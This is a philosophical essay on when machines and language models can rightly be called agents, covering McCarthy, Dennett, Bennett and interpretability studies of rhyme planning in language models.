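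The case of general statements is less clear. The engineer needs some description more general than a list of simulated trips, because even a very fast computer can try the robot on only so many maps. "It takes whichever route it believes is quicker" covers every possible map, but so does a statement she can get from the code, that the program always sends the route with the lower total to the motors. So her description doesn't have to mention beliefs.

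Computing power doesn't help us understand the program, though it might help us repair it, because a computer could try every possible change to the code. But somebody would still have to tell the computer which resulting behaviour was right, and "takes the parcel to the address it was given, by the quickest route" already describes a goal.

The strongest reason to say that a program decides is that it helps us compare programs. Suppose two companies build robots with different chips and planning methods, and both robots take a detour because their maps wrongly show a bridge as closed. Complete simulations would predict both detours, but a person who compared the simulations line by line might never notice that the robots had made the same mistake. McCarthy made a similar point about thermostats, whose mechanisms for measuring temperature vary more than the beliefs he ascribed to them. This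 similarity between machines would exist even if everyone could predict them easily, so he seems to have understated the reason by calling it epistemological. Someone who reserves agency concepts for phenomena not yet understood could reply that "both have a stored entry marking the bridge as closed" captures the similarity just as well. It does, but then the two sides may disagree only about whether to call such an entry a belief.

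In another of McCarthy's examples, the observers know all the physics. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off, with a fixed rule by which a cell's neighbours determine its next state. Working computers can be built out of these cells. McCarthy imagined robots living in the grid that know the rule and the complete starting position. They can simulate their world, but the simulation always runs more slowly than the world does, so it never catches up with the present. He claimed, without a proof, that such a robot would need to ascribe beliefs and goals to the other robots in order to compete or cooperate with them. If so, a complete description is not enough for anyone who has to act in the world they are describing. Someone outside the grid with a fast enough computer could predict the robots by simulation alone.

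### Deliberate action in a simplified model

McCarthy's most original idea was about what happens to a word like "deliberate" as the description of a machine gets more detailed. He wanted to call a machine's action deliberate if the machine would have acted differently had its intentions been different. Applying this test requires knowing what it means to change the machine's intentions and nothing else.

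A simple model of the robot contains its intention and its time estimates for routes A and B. Suppose the robot intends to take the quickest route in delivery mode and the longest in battery-test mode. With estimates of 12 minutes for A and 9 for B, the model gives route B when the intention is "quickest" and route A when it is "longest". Because changing only the intention changes the route, taking route B was a deliberate action. If a tow truck had dragged the robot along route B, changing the intention would have made no difference, and the trip would merely have happened to the robot.

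This works because the model's states are all the possible combinations of the three values (their *Cartesian product*), so anyone can change one value and keep the other two. The world isn't divided up this way. For the robot to have been in battery-test mode, perhaps a technician would have had to send it out from the workshop an hour later, when the traffic was heavier and the estimates were 20 and 25. B would then have been the longest route, and the robot would still have taken it. Or perhaps a stray electrical fault would have had to switch the mode at the last moment. A full physical description allows for both histories and many others, and it doesn't single one out as the same situation with a different intention.

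McCarthy therefore defined deliberate action *relative to an approximate theory*. Such a theory leaves out most of the world, and it can contain quantities that have no counterpart in the detailed theory underneath. He accepted that a useful concept of this kind may seem to vanish if people examine it too closely, but he didn't think that made it vague. Two ski instructors might disagree about whether a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees or because he had his weight on the wrong ski. They can settle it by watching a film of the fall, because they share a theory of skiing, and they don't have to imagine a whole alternative universe in which the pupil bent his knees.

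The question about alternative histories no longer has a definite answer, but the robot has lost nothing, and many ordinary causal claims have the same problem. "The vase broke because the cat pushed it" also depends on what else would have been different if the cat hadn't. Someone who reserves agency concepts for things not yet understood might take the missing answer as a concession, since the concept disappears just when the explanation is complete. But it hardly disappears for the robot, because engineers build memories in which one value can change while the rest stay the same. The engineer can stop the robot at the junction, switch its mode and watch it take the other route. It may not be possible to change one part of a brain so neatly. If it isn't, people can give "deliberate" a more precise meaning for a simple machine than for each other.

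A bigger worry is that simplified models are easy to invent. Someone could write one in which a stone intends to stay where it is and would float away if it intended otherwise. McCarthy dealt with this by setting criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs and goals together. Beliefs should mostly come from observation or follow from earlier beliefs, they should be reasonably consistent, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. It is also better to account for the behaviour with fewer beliefs, so a stone should be ascribed none, because its behaviour can be explained without them.

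These criteria also help to choose between two interpretations that fit the same behaviour. The robot might have taken route B because it wanted to be early and believed B was quicker, or because it wanted to be late and believed B was slower. Both explanations predict the turn equally well, but the traffic service had just reported that B was quicker, so the second requires the robot to hold a belief that contradicts its data. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) wrote that rival interpretations are rare and arise only where the problem has some symmetry, as this one does. He compared them to rival solutions of a coded message, which almost never has two sensible solutions unless it is very short.

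None of this forces a reserver to concede. McCarthy distinguished questions inside an approximate theory, such as whether this turn was deliberate, from the question of whether to accept the theory. The reserver can agree that the turn was deliberate by the theory's standards and still doubt that the theory describes what goes on in people.

### Wishful names and simple wires

Three years before McCarthy's paper, McDermott complained about programmers who call a loop "UNDERSTAND", and he included himself among them. Such names tend to describe what programmers would like the program to do. In the passage that *wishful mnemonics* reprints, he wrote that the programmer is guilty "until proven innocent" and may mislead a lot of people, most of all himself.

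This conflicts with McCarthy less than it seems. McCarthy required an ascription to distinguish the machine's present state from other states it might be in. "The robot believes the bridge is closed" meets this requirement, because at other times the robot believes the bridge is open. The name UNDERSTAND doesn't distinguish between states, because the loop has that name whatever the program is doing. McCarthy also didn't think the programmer's labels settled what a program believes. He discussed a program that would store its beliefs as sentences, and conceded that it would be embarrassing if his own criteria favoured an entirely different set of beliefs.

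The advice about repairs is more open to objection. McCarthy recommended thinking about a faulty program in terms of what its designer intended, but McDermott thought the designer was the person most likely to be fooled about what the program does. Suppose the robot has a routine called CHECK_FOR_CHILDREN that detects anything under four feet tall. An engineer who trusts the name will not suspect that routine when the robot refuses to pass a postbox.

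In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary machines so simple that the reader knows every wire. One has a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side, and each sensor makes the wheel on its own side turn faster in brighter light. If there is a lamp to the left, the left wheel turns faster, so the vehicle swerves right, away from the lamp. Braitenberg called it a coward. If the builder crosses the wires, the vehicle turns towards the lamp, speeds up and crashes into it, and looks aggressive. If the builder uncrosses the wires and makes light slow the wheels instead, the vehicle approaches the lamp and comes to rest facing it, as if in love.

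Some of the later vehicles do nothing until a signal passes a threshold, then set off suddenly. Braitenberg remarked, partly as a joke, that people watching them would think they were pondering their decisions. The remark is useful to both sides. Reservers can say that if two wires can make a vehicle look afraid, looking afraid is poor evidence of fear. Retainers can point out that the reader, who knows the wiring, still finds "coward" handy for remembering what the vehicle does.

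McCarthy's tests give a more exact answer. "It dislikes light" is true of the cowardly vehicle at every moment, so it distinguishes that vehicle from the aggressive one but gives no information about its present state. The builder has to rewire the coward to make it like light. The robot's turn at the junction counted as deliberate because the robot has a mode that can change while its estimates stay the same. An observer might not be able to tell the two kinds of machine apart from outside, so here knowing the mechanism helps people decide which agency concepts to apply.

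Braitenberg also observed that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out from its behaviour how it operates, and that observers tend to overestimate its complexity. He gives his readers the wiring diagram, but nobody has an equivalent for today's most capable programs.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights on a vast amount of text until it predicts the next token well. As with the network that plays go, the developers have a complete description of the network but, at least at first, understand very little about how it works.

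*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger "like a starving rabbit". Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that its researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

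A single neuron in such a network is typically involved in many unrelated computations, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. The second network has 30 million *features*, few of which are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "rabbit". For a given piece of text, the researchers traced which features raised or lowered the activity of which others. The result described the imitation, so they treated it as a hypothesis about Claude and tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

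The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The features also affected the words before the rhyme, such as the "like" that sets up the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. The resulting lines didn't always make sense. For example, a poem about a bot named Claude included a line about trying to be "helpful and green".

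This experiment tests McCarthy's counterfactual. The researchers kept the first line the same, changed the word the second line was going to end with, and got a different second line. If the active "rabbit" feature counts as an intention, then ending the line with "rabbit" was a deliberate action by his definition.

McDermott might have objected to the name "planning feature", however. The "green" feature is active wherever the word "green" appears, even misspelled, and isn't specific to planning. Renaming it G0034 wouldn't change the result, because the apparent planning is the feature's effect at the line break on everything that follows.

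The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their imitation of the model missed them or because the model doesn't always plan. They got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those results captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. They also took as given which earlier tokens the network draws on at each step, without explaining why it draws on them.

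Later researchers have argued about what should count as planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires an internal representation of a future token that influences all the tokens leading up to it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain why being able to read a future word off the network isn't enough. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is entirely predictable but doesn't plan. They require a representation that causes the model to produce the word later (forward planning) and also to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). In "the capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" early on, but it doesn't need that representation to write "is".

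In the sentence "someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" depends on the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 family of models on sentences like this and found that features for the noun were already active before the article. Suppressing these features made the models worse at choosing "an", and boosting them to five times their usual strength greatly improved the models that had been failing. Both changes had almost no effect on "a", which the models choose by default. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters got "an" right consistently. When writing couplets, the models often had a rhyme ready in advance, but even the larger ones seldom chose the earlier words in the line to lead up to it.

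Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of models. In the largest model of each family, they could identify the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. The other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, hardly ever switched. They relied on the last word of the first line throughout, and the information at the line break seems to have had no effect.

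*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that simpler interventions can change the rhyme in many models, but its test for forward planning is less demanding. The test only requires that changing the activity at an earlier point changes the later rhyme in a predictable way. Its neater test for backward planning is to delete the last word of a finished line and have the model fill it in again. If the model wrote the line to end in "trick", it should fill in "trick" more often than it would at the end of other lines.

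These studies pose a problem for the ignorance thesis. The researchers who studied Claude began with the less agent-like hypothesis, improvisation, and gave it up after looking inside the model. Partial knowledge of the mechanism made them more willing to talk about plans. For most of the models Ma and Rui examined, such knowledge gave a reason not to use the word "plan", at least for what happens at the line break. A defender of the thesis can still say that people will stop using the word once someone explains the rest of the network, but it isn't obvious why that would matter, since the part people call a plan is the part they understand best.

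### "Just predicting the next word"

Many people think that no such finding could matter. Engineers trained the model to predict the next token, and it outputs only probabilities for that token. These people argue that it is therefore just predicting the next word, and that anyone who says it plans, believes or decides is imagining things. They sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

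Next-word prediction describes what goes into the training and what comes out of the network. It leaves open what happens in between. The robot only ever sends signals to its motors, and a chess program only ever outputs moves, but nobody thinks this explains how either of them picks one. One good way to predict the next word of a couplet is to settle on the rhyme first. (For chatbots the description of the training isn't complete either, because developers go on to train them on other things, such as people's ratings of their answers.)

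*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how a model's answers varied with a quantity the researchers controlled. It argues that next-token prediction explains a mechanism but not the finding, because nobody could have predicted the results just from knowing that the model predicts tokens. This is correct, but it doesn't support the claim that models decide, because the study makes claims only about behaviour. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives a more direct reason to doubt that models only learn correlations between words, because researchers have found representations of the world inside them that affect what they produce. It proposes asking which measurable property would count as understanding, instead of whether models understand.

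A better version of the argument concerns evidence. If a model writes "I decided to end on rabbit", its training on human writing is enough to explain the sentence, since people often write such things, so the sentence is weak evidence that the model decided anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on attempts to debunk talk of minds in language models, discusses this strategy and another based on how easily the models' apparent abilities break down in unfamiliar cases. It concludes that neither is decisive. It allows ascribing relatively undemanding states such as beliefs and desires, and recommends more caution about consciousness. The evidence about rhymes supports this view because it doesn't depend on anything the model wrote about itself. Researchers could have found the same features, and the same effects of suppressing them, in a model that had never used the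 word "decide".

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They think it is a fallacy to argue that a system can't have a mind because it is "just" some low-level thing, and they prefer to start from what anyone can observe. People ask a model questions and it answers them. Answering requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and acting requires intention, so they conclude that the model has all three. A reserver will object to the first step, because "answers" may already be an agency word. McDermott would then want a duller description, such as "produces relevant text after a question". The argument may also apply to too many systems. A car's navigation system answers questions about the way to the station, but few people would conclude from this that it has intentions. Cappelen and Dever could say that it doesn't really answer, but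 they would then need to explain what it lacks, which would probably require looking at how it works.

In the meantime, researchers need names for these things. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has applied McDermott's warning to current AI and recommends more precise, deflationary language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more tolerant, accepting human terms as shorthand if the writer makes their scope explicit and doesn't infer underlying capacities from a similarity in function. That standard would allow "The model had a rhyme ready at the line break, and the line changed when we changed it," but probably not "The model is a planner."

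Such words can also lead researchers to look in the wrong place. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and concluded that human-like terms are often useful but may constrain how people develop language models. One of its examples is the assumption that a language model must reason in natural language, as people do when they talk a problem through. Researchers who looked for Claude's plan in the words it wrote would have missed it, because Claude did not write "rabbit" until the end of the line.

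## What would a perfect physical predictor miss?

In 1971 Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful for well-designed systems, such as the best chess computers, that nobody could practically predict in another way. Whether another method is practical depends on the predictor as well as the computer. Dennett accepted that something is therefore an intentional system only relative to how a particular observer predicts it.

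The delivery robot could then be an intentional system for the shopkeeper, who can't read its code, but not for the engineer, who can. That may not seem to matter much for a robot, but the same reasoning applies to people. If neuroscientists learned to predict a woman's choices from her neurons, she would stop being an agent from their point of view, although nothing about her had changed. Defenders of the ignorance thesis could hardly ask for more. (McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to programs have the same weakness wherever they rest on what people can't find out.)

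Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, tried to remove this dependence on the observer by defining a believer as any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great quantity. He then considered a possible counterexample. Someone could treat the lectern in his lecture hall as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and the prediction that it will stay put would always come true. Dennett excluded the lectern because everyone already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people and chess computers, the stance often gives predictions that nobody could get in another way, but this distinction still depends on what observers can do.

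### Nozick's Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. By tracking the particles on Wall Street, they can predict days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average, without considering what anyone wants. If something is a believer only when predicting it requires the intentional stance, then people are not believers from the Martians' point of view, and agency exists only for observers with limited minds.

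Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something objective, because whether the stance would work doesn't depend on whether an observer chooses to take it. In his first example, a stockbroker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict exactly how his finger will move on the phone and how his vocal cords will vibrate. They could still miss that the market would have gone the same way if he had dialled with another finger or spoken more hoarsely, or if a different broker had placed the order. Dennett compares this to an engine, which someone hasn't understood if they don't realise that many differently built spark plugs would do the same job in the same socket.

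The Martians could recover part of what they missed. They could rerun the day with other finger movements, notice that the market always came out the same, and group the movements by their common effect. That would give them something close to the concept of an order, without any concept of belief.

Another remark of Dennett's is harder for them to deal with. He says that what people do sometimes depends on whether they believe a certain thing, and on none of the countless other ways in which they are alike or different. Suppose a rumour spreads that General Motors is about to recall a million cars. One broker reads it, another overhears it in a lift, a third guesses it from a colleague's face, and all three sell. Different physical events have reached their eyes and ears, and they place their orders with different movements, but they share the belief that the company is in trouble.

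In Dennett's second example, a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers the phone in her kitchen. She asks the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate far more, including how the car slows at a junction five miles away and so avoids a collision. The Earthling's success without these calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

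When Dennett presented this in Oxford, someone in the audience objected that the Martian could also calculate what the Earthling would say, and so wouldn't be surprised to hear it. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that this chunk of mechanism had produced a true sentence about the car while cut off from the events the Martian needed to know about.

McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, reply with an example about a rock. An Earthling sees nothing on a rugged slope that a rolling rock could get stuck on, and predicts that the rock will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate from each moment to the next has to work out every bounce, and should find this prediction equally magical. Yet nobody thinks the rock wants to reach the bottom. The contest therefore shows that a step-by-step calculation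 can miss a pattern, but not that the pattern involves beliefs and desires.

The rock and the driver still differ. If someone builds a wall across the slope, the rock stops at the wall. If the police close the road, the driver takes another one, and if the first shop has run out of wine, he tries a second. The Earthling can predict this without knowing which roads and shops, by assuming that the driver wants to get home with a bottle. This flexibility seems a much better reason to talk about goals than the Martian's surprise.

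Dennett noticed another flaw in his story. A Martian who enters a contest with an Earthling treats the Earthling as an opponent with beliefs and a desire to win, and so already sees at least one human being as an agent. He considered disguising the Earthling as a Martian, but decided that the flaw was instructive, because beings who observe, theorise and communicate have to treat themselves as agents, whatever they know about their physics. The Martians would therefore have the concept of agency even if they failed to apply it to us. That seems right, but having the concept doesn't give them a reason to apply it to us. We have it too, and we don't apply it to storms. A Martian might think of humanity as a kind of weather, and only examples like the stockbroker and the driver would give it a reason not to.

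The definition in *True Believers* also covers the thermostat. Dennett accepted it as a believer of the most minimal kind, but he doubted that its beliefs were about temperature, because the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment. He then imagined giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until it is hard to imagine it working anywhere except in a heated building. At that point, he thought, it has beliefs about heat, though there was no single moment when it acquired them. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy likened the thermostat to the number one and complained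 that Dennett's criteria were like starting the number system at 2.

The part of the delivery robot that picks routes is much like the original thermostat, since a shop could use the same calculations to choose between suppliers. The map, motors and traffic data tie the robot more firmly to streets. So if the robot has beliefs, we can learn a lot about their subject matter by examining the mechanism.

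### Patterns as short descriptions

*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) gives a more exact account of what the Martians would miss. Dennett printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars. His program then flipped some of the dots at random. A sender can list the colour of every dot in a frame, which takes 900 bits, or give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett proposes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list.

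Suppose it takes 50 bits to state the rule and the number of wrong dots. The sender must then say where the wrong dots are. There are about 2<sup>70</sup> ways to place 9 wrong dots among 900, so picking out the right one takes about 70 bits. The same calculation for noisier frames gives:

| Wrong dots | Bits for the rule | Bits to locate the wrong dots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 | 70 | 120 |
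| 225 | 50 | 725 | 775 |
| 450 | 50 | 895 | 945 |

The rule still saves 125 bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but when half are wrong, the bars have disappeared and the rule only makes the message longer.

Dennett says such a pattern exists if there is a shorter description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Someone who receives the frame as a string of letters and digits may never notice the bars, and someone with a perfect memory may not care about them, but neither fact affects the totals in the table. This removes most of the relativity from his 1971 account. A shorter description of the stockbroker's behaviour exists even though the Martians don't need it.

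Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, the grid of cells that McCarthy filled with robots. It has no hidden mechanism, since a single rule determines everything and every cell is visible. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of these cells. (Dennett quotes an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a machine that contains a general-purpose computer and can also copy itself.) To predict the computer's next move, an observer could apply the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps, or just look for a good move. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly, but a person can do it in their head. The intentional pattern is there even though the only thing the observer doesn't know is the result of a very long calculation. This is strong evidence against one version of the ignorance thesis, that agency is only a mechanism somebody has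 yet to understand.

Observers still have some choice about which pattern to use. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what their acquaintance Ella believes and wants. Both usually predict her correctly. When they disagree, each is right some of the time, and each attributes his own failures to noise. If neither can find anything in his failures that would improve his theory, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Nozick's objection doesn't apply here, since both patterns are in Ella's behaviour and a cleverer observer could find both. But if Dennett is right, some questions about what Ella wanted have no answer.

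### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett was on Dennett's side, but thought he had never made it a firm principle when people are entitled to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. Chemical explanations of an animal's movements use principles that apply more widely and can be more precise, so why not always prefer them? Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives four possible answers:

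1. Some movements have an explanation in terms of thoughts and wants but no chemical one.
2. An intentional explanation unites behaviour that no single chemical explanation covers.
3. People often don't know the chemical explanation, so they make do with the intentional one.
4. Nobody needs a justification, because people may look at an animal however they like.

Bennett defended the second answer. He thought that nobody still believed the first. The third uses the ignorance thesis as an excuse, and the fourth would apply equally well to the lectern. He complained that Dennett sometimes resorted to the third and often sounded as if he meant the fourth.

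According to Bennett's *unity condition*, stated in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, a system has genuine beliefs and goals only if a single intentional account covers some class of its behaviour and no single mechanistic generalisation covers that class.

Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical in the water. This gets it fed, but one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, and there is nothing left for a desire to explain. Another animal goes after food in response to various sights, smells and sounds, and gets it by running, swimming, climbing or killing. The stimuli have no sensory feature in common, and the movements use different muscles. What unites these occasions is that each time the animal has evidence that it can do something to get food, and does it. A physiologist could explain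 any one of these episodes more deeply than "it wanted food" does, but a collection of such explanations wouldn't show what the episodes have in common. (Bennett speaks of evidence because animals make mistakes. A fox that digs for a rabbit that has already left is in a situation much like those in which digging works.)

Consider a thermostat set to keep a room at about 68 degrees. Its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. The intentional account, "It does what it can to keep the room close to 68," covers the same events as this one mechanical rule. Bennett thinks that in such a case we should prefer the mechanical account and that the intentional one is false.

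Bennett's argument depends on whether there is a single mechanism behind the behaviour, not on whether anyone knows about it. He said this in reply to Davidson, who had taken him to mean that an animal could lose its claim to beliefs and desires because somebody discovered such a mechanism. On his view, a householder who has no idea how a thermostat works is still wrong to say that it wants the room warmer, while a zoologist who learns everything about the food-seeking animal can go on saying that it wants food.

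Bennett can also explain why agency sometimes seems to vanish when people discover a mechanism. A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue appears to want the fly. If one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement turned out to control all of this behaviour, people might say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" On the ignorance thesis, people react this way whenever they find a mechanism, but on Bennett's view they do so when they find that a single mechanism explains all the behaviour. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with just one way of catching flies might still want them. Bennett answered that such a creature would satisfy his condition if it recognised flies by many different clues. If it relied on a single clue, he said, few people would insist that it wanted anything.

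The delivery robot does badly by this standard. Its inputs are always travel times, and it always sends the route with the lower total to its motors. Varying the travel times doesn't help, because Bennett attributes cases that differ only in a few parameter settings to one mechanism. The condition is a matter of degree, so a robot that could also take a lift, ask a passer-by for directions or hand the parcel to a neighbour would come closer to meeting it.

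Counting mechanisms is harder than these examples suggest. A chess program chooses all its moves, in a huge variety of positions, by a single procedure of listing moves, looking ahead and scoring the results. Bennett wants a mechanistic generalisation to classify stimuli by their intrinsic features, and the positions in which the program moves its rook may have nothing visible in common. By that standard the program contains many mechanisms, which can share most of their parts, although a programmer would probably count only one. Brains might raise the same difficulty if much of what they do turned out to come from one general learning procedure.

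Bennett also saw that a description can unite cases without explaining them. He imagined a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are the only cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" unites the cases, but it doesn't explain why he hates Detroit or give a reason to think he will hate the next such city. Similarly, if an animal's food-getting mechanisms had come together by coincidence, someone who had seen it run, swim and climb for food would have no reason to expect it to dig. Bennett says there could be a reason if the mechanisms survived in the animal's ancestors because they brought in food, or if the animal can learn what brings in food.

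### What an unneeded pattern explains

Bennett assumed that we can explain behaviour only if we have something that would have let us predict it. The Martians don't need such a thing, but it can allow a prediction even if nobody uses it to make one.

A Martian that could already simulate the world with any change it liked would gain no new predictions by learning that the animal wants food, even about what the animal would have done in other circumstances. But it would learn why so many of the simulations end with the animal eating. Similarly, a calculator can add any two odd numbers correctly without using the theorem that their sum is even, but someone who used it to add a billion such pairs and never noticed that all the answers were even would have missed something about odd numbers.

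Dennett's example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window suggests that such patterns also help people work out what causes what. He compares the sign's power to draw a crowd in New York and in Tokyo. Its colour and lettering matter less than what passers-by take it to mean, so translating the sign would do more to increase the crowd in Tokyo than repainting it would.

Stich (2011) doesn't think these patterns are what people have in mind when they talk about beliefs. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprinted critique that he wrote before *Real Patterns*, he objects that Dennett's intentional systems are ideally rational and people aren't. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. An ideally rational agent can't be bad at sums,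 so people who adopted Dennett's concept of belief couldn't say this about the boy.

Dennett's later allowance for noise helps only a little, because mistakes like the boy's often follow a pattern. If he always forgets to carry, someone who knows this can predict his wrong answers. Dennett sometimes suggested starting with ideal rationality and correcting for each person's failings. Stich would rather compare other people with ourselves. We easily ascribe beliefs to someone whose mistakes we can imagine making, but struggle to do so when someone's reasoning is nothing like ours. He also doubts that evolution makes animals rational. An animal that once fell ill after a meal and now avoids all similar food may be safer even though many of its beliefs about food are false.

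Stich's other objection concerns internal processes. Dennett had conceded that people would be shaken to discover that some of their fellow humans were organic puppets under remote control from Mars. Stich asks why they should be, on Dennett's account, since the intentional stance would predict the puppets' behaviour as well as anyone else's, and so their behaviour shows the same pattern. If the puppets nevertheless don't believe or choose anything, agency must depend partly on what produces the behaviour. The puppets could also satisfy Bennett's unity condition, but Bennett claimed only that the condition was necessary. He expected there to be further requirements on the route from stimulus to response, which he left open.

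Learning how the puppets work is a good reason to stop calling them agents, because the investigators find that someone else has been making the decisions. A neuroscientist who traces a woman's choice to activity in her own brain has not found that someone else made it.

### Which patterns are real?

If any shorter description is enough to make a pattern real, there may be too many real patterns. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, give the example of a million-digit string in which 0 and 1 alternate. "Print 01 half a million times" is far shorter than the string, but so is "print 0101 a quarter of a million times", and nobody would want to count that as a second discovery. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross therefore proposed that a pattern is real only if a description of the world would be incomplete without it.

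Suñé and Martínez argue that Ladyman and Ross's definition doesn't enforce this requirement. They base a new one on *conditional complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints the data when given some other information. This measure can show whether a pattern still makes the program shorter once another pattern is available. In the case of the string, the second rule doesn't make the program any shorter once the first is given.

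The Martians might welcome this. A program that starts with the laws of physics and the position and motion of every particle this morning can print everything the stockbroker's body does today (ignoring any randomness in the physics). Adding that he wanted shares in General Motors wouldn't make the program any shorter, so his desire seems as redundant as the second rule.

Whether a description in terms of desires is redundant depends on the data. If the data are the movements of every particle throughout the day, the laws and the starting positions summarize them very well, and desires add nothing. But suppose the data only record which cars stopped at which houses in a city, and who got out carrying what. That list might fill a few books, whereas the position of every particle in the city wouldn't fit into all the world's libraries, so the physical description can't shorten the list. A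 description of where people live, whom they have invited and what they like to drink could well be shorter.

In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman thinks patterns throughout the sciences depend on scale in this way. Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. A few particles in a vast space still obey their own laws, but they are nothing like an ideal gas, so Boyle's law does not describe them. For Ladyman, something is real if it is indispensable to generalisations that extend to new cases and help predict and explain them. An observer can choose the scale but does not determine which patterns exist at that scale, so a Martian who chose the same scale would find the same ones.

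Ladyman also warns that the Game of Life is in some ways a misleading model here. The small shapes called gliders, which seem to crawl across its grid, show up only in the states of the cells, whereas scientists accepted atoms and tectonic plates because several independent kinds of evidence supported them. There is even less evidence for the lectern's supposed beliefs than for the gliders, since all we have is that the lectern doesn't move. A stockbroker's belief that a company is sound shows in what he buys, what he tells his clients and how surprised he is by bad news. The robot is somewhere in between. Its estimate of 9 minutes for route B affects which way it goes and, if it texts the customer, the arrival time it gives. The engineer can also find the same number in its memory.

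## Can agency be measured, and does the result depend on the observer?

If a system counts as an agent when talk of its goals predicts its behaviour well, it should be possible to measure how well. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to do this, treating Dennett's physical and intentional stances as rival hypotheses. An observer can describe a system as a *device* by stating directly how it responds to each input, or as an *agent* by stating what it is trying to achieve and working out which actions would achieve it. The observer then compares how probable each kind of description made the system's observed behaviour.

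Each hypothesis covers many models. The observer lists possible devices, weights each by how plausible it seems in advance, and averages the probabilities they give to the behaviour. (Statisticians call such a weighted average a *mixture*.) Call the result D. A second mixture, of agents with different goals, gives a figure A in the same way. If the observer initially thinks that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

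P(agent) = A ÷ (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device models respond only to what is in the next cell and to the direction of the last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion different rules. Their agent models want one of the balloons, know the map, and take the best step towards the balloon except for some unknown rate of mistakes. The results for six paths were:

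| Path of the triangle | P(agent) |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles | almost 0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | almost 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 0.999 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | almost 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | almost 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

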